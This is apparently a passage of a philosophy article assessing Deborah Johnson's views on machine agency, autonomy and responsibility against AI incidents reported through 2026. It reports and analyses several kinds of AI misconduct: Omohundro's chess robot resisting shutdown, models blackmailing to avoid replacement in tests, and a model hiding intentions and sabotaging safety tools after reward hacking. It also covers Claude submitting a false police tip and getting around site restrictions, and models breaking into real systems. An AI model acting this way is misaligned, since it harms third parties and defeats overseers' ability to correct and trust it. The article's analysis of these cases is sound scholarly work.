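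Yet Johnson and Powers wrote that they wanted "to reveal the moral agency of computers", which is hard to reconcile with Johnson and Miller's advice to avoid such language. In *Artefactual Agency and Artefactual Moral Agency*, Johnson and Noorman (2014) removed much of the conflict by distinguishing three meanings of agency. An artifact can be an agent because it has effects, or because it performs a task for someone. In both cases they were willing to call it a moral agent if the effects or the task mattered morally. They allowed that a landmine might be an "immoral agent" in the second sense. The third kind requires moral autonomy, the capacity to choose freely how to act, and they did not extend it to artifacts.

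They warned that the word "autonomous" makes it easy to confuse these meanings. Johnson's refrigerator is autonomous in the sense that it controls its own temperature, but it does not choose to keep her milk cold. Even its independence is limited, since it works only if she pays her electricity bill and the power company's employees come to work. Tollon accepts agency in the first two senses but thinks talk of moral autonomy adds an unnecessary dispute about free will.

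Johnson and Noorman also argued that people delegate tasks to machines but never responsibility. An author might let a literary agent negotiate a contract and expect her to use her own judgment and explain her decisions. But if a clock runs backward, it is broken rather than irresponsible. They added that people let a machine's behavior vary only when they don't care about the variation, as when a clock is off by a few milliseconds.

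That last claim is not true of a program that negotiates a contract for someone. Its user cares a great deal about what it agrees to, but still wants it to respond to offers that nobody foresaw. Such a program has some of the literary agent's discretion, so discretion can't distinguish the two. The better reason to treat them differently is that the literary agent can answer for her decisions and suffer the consequences of a bad one.

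### Robots and animals

Animals seem to offer another middle position, since they act for themselves but people don't hold them morally responsible. Floridi and Sanders compared artificial agents with search-and-rescue dogs. In *Why robots should not be treated like animals* (2018), Johnson and Verdicchio argued that such comparisons are misleading about the moral status of humanoid robots, legal liability, and how people's treatment of robots affects how they treat each other.

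Animals differ from robots in moral status mainly because animals can suffer. A kicked dog yelps because it is in pain, but a robot may yelp only because an engineer gave it a sensor and a loudspeaker. If a robot could suffer, that would be a reason to protect it whether or not it resembled a dog. But people may have to decide how to treat a machine before they know whether it can suffer.

The comparison is also a poor guide to liability. When a dog bites a visitor, it makes sense to hold the owner liable, because the owner controls the dog and nobody designed it. But a company designs a robot and may keep updating its software after selling it. A rule that treated the robot like a dog could make the owner pay for the company's mistake.

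The effect on how people treat each other is harder to judge. Formosa and Ryan argue that treating humanoid robots badly could encourage people to treat human beings badly, which would be a reason to treat the robots well even if they have no moral status. Immanuel Kant made a similar argument about cruelty to animals. But a man who kicks a robot may be sure that it feels none of the pain a dog would feel, and he may be no more likely to hurt anyone than an actor who stabs someone on stage. Formosa and Ryan's worry does not depend on robots being like animals, though, because a child who gets used to shouting orders at a humanoid robot might start shouting at his sister. Only a study of children's behavior could show whether this happens.

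## Were she and Verdicchio right that fear of autonomous AI is misdirected?

In the mid-2010s Bill Gates, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and other public figures warned that AI could get out of control. Johnson and Verdicchio thought careless language caused much of this fear. In *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), they argued that the public misunderstood what engineers mean by an "autonomous" machine and overlooked the human decisions that go into making one. In *AI Anxiety*, a shorter article, they concluded that people had good reasons to be anxious about AI, but that the anxiety should be about people rather than programs.

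### What makes a program autonomous

One of their examples is a program that buys shares in whichever company scores best on criteria its designers wrote. When two companies tie, one version of the program asks its user to choose, while another picks the older company, the first alphabetically, or one at random.

Johnson and Verdicchio held that a machine is autonomous to the extent that its course of action is settled at run time, by conditions in its environment and without human intervention. The second version of the trading program seems more autonomous because it needs no help, and what it does depends on data that arrive while it is running. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers also needs no help, but nobody would call it autonomous, because the programmer settles every step while writing it.

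Human autonomy is the freedom on which Johnson based moral agency in 2006. She and Verdicchio argued that when people hear of an autonomous machine, they imagine something that has free will and its own interests and that no programming could control.

They granted that autonomous machines are often unpredictable, but traced this to what people don't know. Someone who hasn't seen the market data, for example, can't tell which shares a trading program will buy. The unpredictability also has limits. Nobody can predict the exact path a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, will take across a floor, but anyone can see that it won't fly or climb the walls, because it lacks the parts. Someone who read its software and found no operation for calculating the square root of 2 could be equally sure that the Roomba would never do so.

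Johnson and Verdicchio thought the same limits applied to machines that learn. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned racial slurs from Twitter users and repeated them, but only the content of its tweets was unpredictable. It did not learn to do other things, such as use internet banking. They concluded that the behavior of such machines is "in the control of the humans that design them".

The definition is good because it explains how a machine can run without supervision and still have no freedom. The conclusion about control is less secure. The Roomba is reassuring because it can do so little, but a machine that can do much more could stay within its limits and still do something terrible.

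### The chess robot that will not be switched off

Johnson and Verdicchio used the term "sociotechnical blindness" for overlooking the people and decisions that shape an AI system. People decide which research to pay for, what hardware to connect, where to install a system and who will monitor it. Predictions of an AI takeover usually leave these decisions out. Johnson and Verdicchio compared such predictions to imagining a stock exchange where programs keep trading after everyone has lost interest in money and no companies are left.

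They mainly criticized Steve Omohundro, who had described a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. He argued that it would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, kill them if necessary, and break into computers and rob banks to get more resources for chess.

A robot built to play chess could resist being switched off even if no one gave it a wish to survive. Suppose it can predict the results of its actions and chooses whichever action will lead to the most good chess. If someone unplugs it, it will play no more chess, so a plan that prevents the unplugging scores higher than one that allows it. Its goal also gives it no reason to avoid hurting the person. Changing the goal would not help much, because a machine that is switched off can't pursue other goals either.

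Johnson and Verdicchio replied that a chess robot needs only to move chess pieces. To kill someone, it would also need sensors to locate the victim, an arm that could use a knife, and software to control the arm. "Who put the knife in the hand of the robot?" they asked. They also said that Omohundro had taken a metaphor literally. They argued that anything like self-protection in a robot would have to come from instructions in its memory, put there directly by a programmer or indirectly through machine learning, and that to think otherwise was to believe in magic.

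The point about the knife is a fair criticism of the example but does not answer the argument, which is about any capable machine with a goal. The point about instructions overlooks how the drive is supposed to arise. A route planner avoids a closed bridge because its goal is to arrive quickly, even though its programmer never wrote an instruction to avoid that bridge. Resistance to being unplugged could follow from a goal in the same way. Johnson and Verdicchio were right that the goal itself would come from people, but people do not always foresee what follows from the goals they set.

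Johnson and Verdicchio also conceded a good deal by mentioning machine learning. If an instruction can enter a machine's memory without anyone writing it, it may be there without anyone knowing.

Their better objection was that Omohundro was describing a machine nobody knew how to build. They said behavior like this was impossible with the computing of 2017 "and for the foreseeable future", a prediction that can be checked.

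### The robot dog and the child

Johnson and Verdicchio also answered Andreas Matthias, who in 2004 introduced the idea of a responsibility gap. He imagined an AIBO robot dog that learns by experiment that galloping saves battery power. While galloping around an apartment, it runs into a small child and injures him. Matthias argued that nobody could have foreseen this development, so nobody can justly be held responsible for the injury.

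Johnson and Verdicchio replied that the designers gave the dog the goal of saving power and the ability to gallop, so they should also have programmed it to avoid obstacles. This is convincing because the designers only needed to know that a robot moving around a home might meet a child, not that it would gallop.

The reply works because the danger was obvious. For dangers that no careful designer would have thought of, Johnson and Verdicchio relied on the broader claim that releasing a robot that can harm people is a human act, and that those who release it are responsible for the consequences. The law sometimes takes this view. A quarry owner may have to pay for a neighbor's broken windows even if she set the explosives carefully. But making her pay is different from blaming her. Likewise, the broader claim makes someone responsible for compensating the child's family without settling whether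 anyone did wrong.

### What models learned by 2026

The AI systems that people now worry about are mostly language models, and nobody writes their behavior line by line. Engineers choose the training text and how to score the model's output, and an automatic process then adjusts billions of numbers until the output scores well. Engineers can't find out what the model has learned simply by reading those numbers.

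AI has sometimes learned things its developers did not want. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Researchers trained an experimental model on real programming tasks, and it began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do so.

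The Jerusalem Post reported that in simulations in 2025, models from several companies resorted to blackmail and other self-preserving behavior when they faced replacement. Anthropic said at the time that it had not seen such behavior in real use. The company came to believe that its model had learned this behavior from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

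If Anthropic is right, the model was repeating a pattern in its training text, not working out that it needed to survive, as Omohundro expected. But his conclusion has fared better than Johnson and Verdicchio's prediction, because something that looks like self-protection appeared in ordinary computers within eight years without any programmer asking for it. Johnson and Verdicchio had complained that frightening stories about AI mislead the public, and it now seems that the stories can also influence the machines.

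Anthropic says it has removed this behavior from its newer models. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored perfectly on the blackmail tests but showed a different unwanted behavior in July 2026.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic had assigned the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On the night of July 18, one of these pages was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, writing "I may have information regarding this case" and claiming to remember seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached homicide investigators.

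Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, disclosed this case and others, some of them on websites run by federal, state and local agencies. The company said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reported that in most of them, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

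These cases undermine the argument from the Roomba. A model that operates a web browser also has a short list of basic actions, such as reading, clicking and typing. But Johnson herself pointed out in 1999 that a person alone in a room can disrupt thousands of lives by pressing a few keys. Tay could only post tweets, whereas a model with a browser can act on almost any website that has a form. The model is still limited to its basic actions, as a Roomba is, but that limit is no longer very reassuring.

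The claim about control has also become hard to defend. Dmytro Sizov (2026) reports in the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA that Anthropic considers its alignment training, meant to make models behave as their developers intend, not yet sufficient for skills such as searching the web and using a computer. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. So the designers could still control what the model was connected to, but they could not rely on it to behave as they wanted once it was connected.

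Some of the evidence resembles what Omohundro described. In earlier cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations, and Anthropic found that they "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given". Like Omohundro's chess robot, they did harm while pursuing an assigned task, although in some cases they tried to stop. They showed no sign of seeking power for its own sake.

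### Who has to answer

Johnson and Verdicchio claimed that people can predict and control what autonomous machines do, at least within limits that matter. They also claimed that people remain answerable for what the machines do, which could be true even if the first claim is false.

The Philadelphia police directed all their criticism at Anthropic. They said that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement, and that Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

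Johnson's best reply to the new evidence is that people made every decision that led to the tip. People at Anthropic chose how to train the model, connected it to live websites and sent it to randomly chosen pages. They also wrote its instructions, which barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but left it free to submit forms. Anthropic thought clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, according to a summary by the Korean forum PyTorchKR (2026). Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute made a similar choice when they deliberately gave a model internet access. The model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

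This reply succeeds even if nobody could have predicted the tip. A company that sets off fireworks over a crowd can't predict which rocket will misfire, but it knows that some do and is responsible when one does. Matthias's argument also gets weaker with every published incident. A developer who has read Anthropic's report can't be surprised by what a learning machine does in the way a developer in 2004 might honestly have been.

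One remaining difficulty is deciding who is responsible when several parties are involved. In Philadelphia one company had built the model, written the instructions and run the test, so it was the only candidate. But a travel agency might build a booking assistant on another company's model, and a customer might tell it to get a refund by any means. If the assistant then sends a hotel a forged medical certificate, the developer, the agency and the customer can each blame the other two. Johnson and Verdicchio's approach implies that at least one of them is responsible, but not which one.

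The other difficulty is finding out that anything has happened. Anthropic discovered the false tip on September 28, and the police learned of it only when the company told them on October 7. If Anthropic had not looked through its records, the tip would have stayed in a spam folder, and nobody would have asked the company to explain it, even though the company was answerable for the machine's behavior.

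In *AI Anxiety*, Johnson and Verdicchio advised readers to "follow the humans", meaning those who invest in AI, design it and decide when it has had enough testing. This is good advice, and the police followed it. But they also conceded that "inadequately bounded AI can go out of human control" and that switching it off would have worse consequences as people came to depend on it. The more careful alarmists wanted little more than this. Holding humans responsible for AI is compatible with fearing the AI itself, just as people who live below a badly built dam should blame its engineers but also have reason to fear the water.

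### Adding values to a machine

Developers have responded to such failures partly by training models to behave ethically. Johnson and Verdicchio doubted that this is the right way to think about the problem. In *Ethical AI Is Not about AI* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2023), they questioned the equation "Ethics + AI = Ethical AI". They asked whether ethics is something a computer could compute, since only things of the same kind can be added together.

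Johnson and Verdicchio developed the argument in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values* (2024), where they defined a value as something that a person or group considers important. Code doesn't consider anything important, so they concluded that it contains no values. People attribute values to AI systems because of the systems' effects.

One of their examples is a study of how a social network distributed an advertisement for jobs in science and engineering. The advertisement was gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it. The network auctioned each chance to show an advertisement, and advertisers of consumer products would pay more to reach young women, so they outbid the job advertisement more often. The bias came from the code together with the auction, the advertisers and their ideas about who buys things, so someone looking for prejudice in the code would not have found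 it.

Another example is the Iron Dome, Israel's system for shooting down rockets. Suppose its designers set out to embed the value of defending Israeli lives, and at first it stops every rocket. Hamas then changes its tactics and some rockets get through. The code hasn't changed, and Johnson and Verdicchio asked whether the value had left it. They concluded that the value was never in the code.

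The advertising example is persuasive, but the Iron Dome example is not. A lifeboat that sinks in an exceptional storm was still built to save lives. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel, whom they were criticizing, distinguishes the values designers embed in a thing from those people realize by using it. His distinction accounts for both the lifeboat and the rockets.

Their argument is also hard to reconcile with Johnson's earlier work. In 2006 she held that artifacts themselves can be evaluated morally because of how people have designed them. Its mechanism makes a landmine that disarms itself better than one that stays armed. Johnson could say that the mechanism matters only because people care about the children who might cross the minefield. That is true, but it gives designers a reason to include the mechanism.

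A model that has learned through training to tell the truth in a wide range of situations differs from one that has not, whether or not we call the difference "honesty". Anthropic reports that it got its models to stop resorting to blackmail in tests, which suggests that training can change such tendencies.

But Johnson and Verdicchio were right that changing the model is only part of the job. The words Claude typed into the police form were a false statement about a real murder, though they would have been harmless on a practice page. They mattered because the website was real, investigators might have read the tip, and the family was still waiting for an answer. Johnson and Verdicchio concluded that engineers and computer scientists should not handle such matters alone. The Philadelphia police, for example, could have explained how a false tip affects a murder investigation if someone had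 consulted them before the test.
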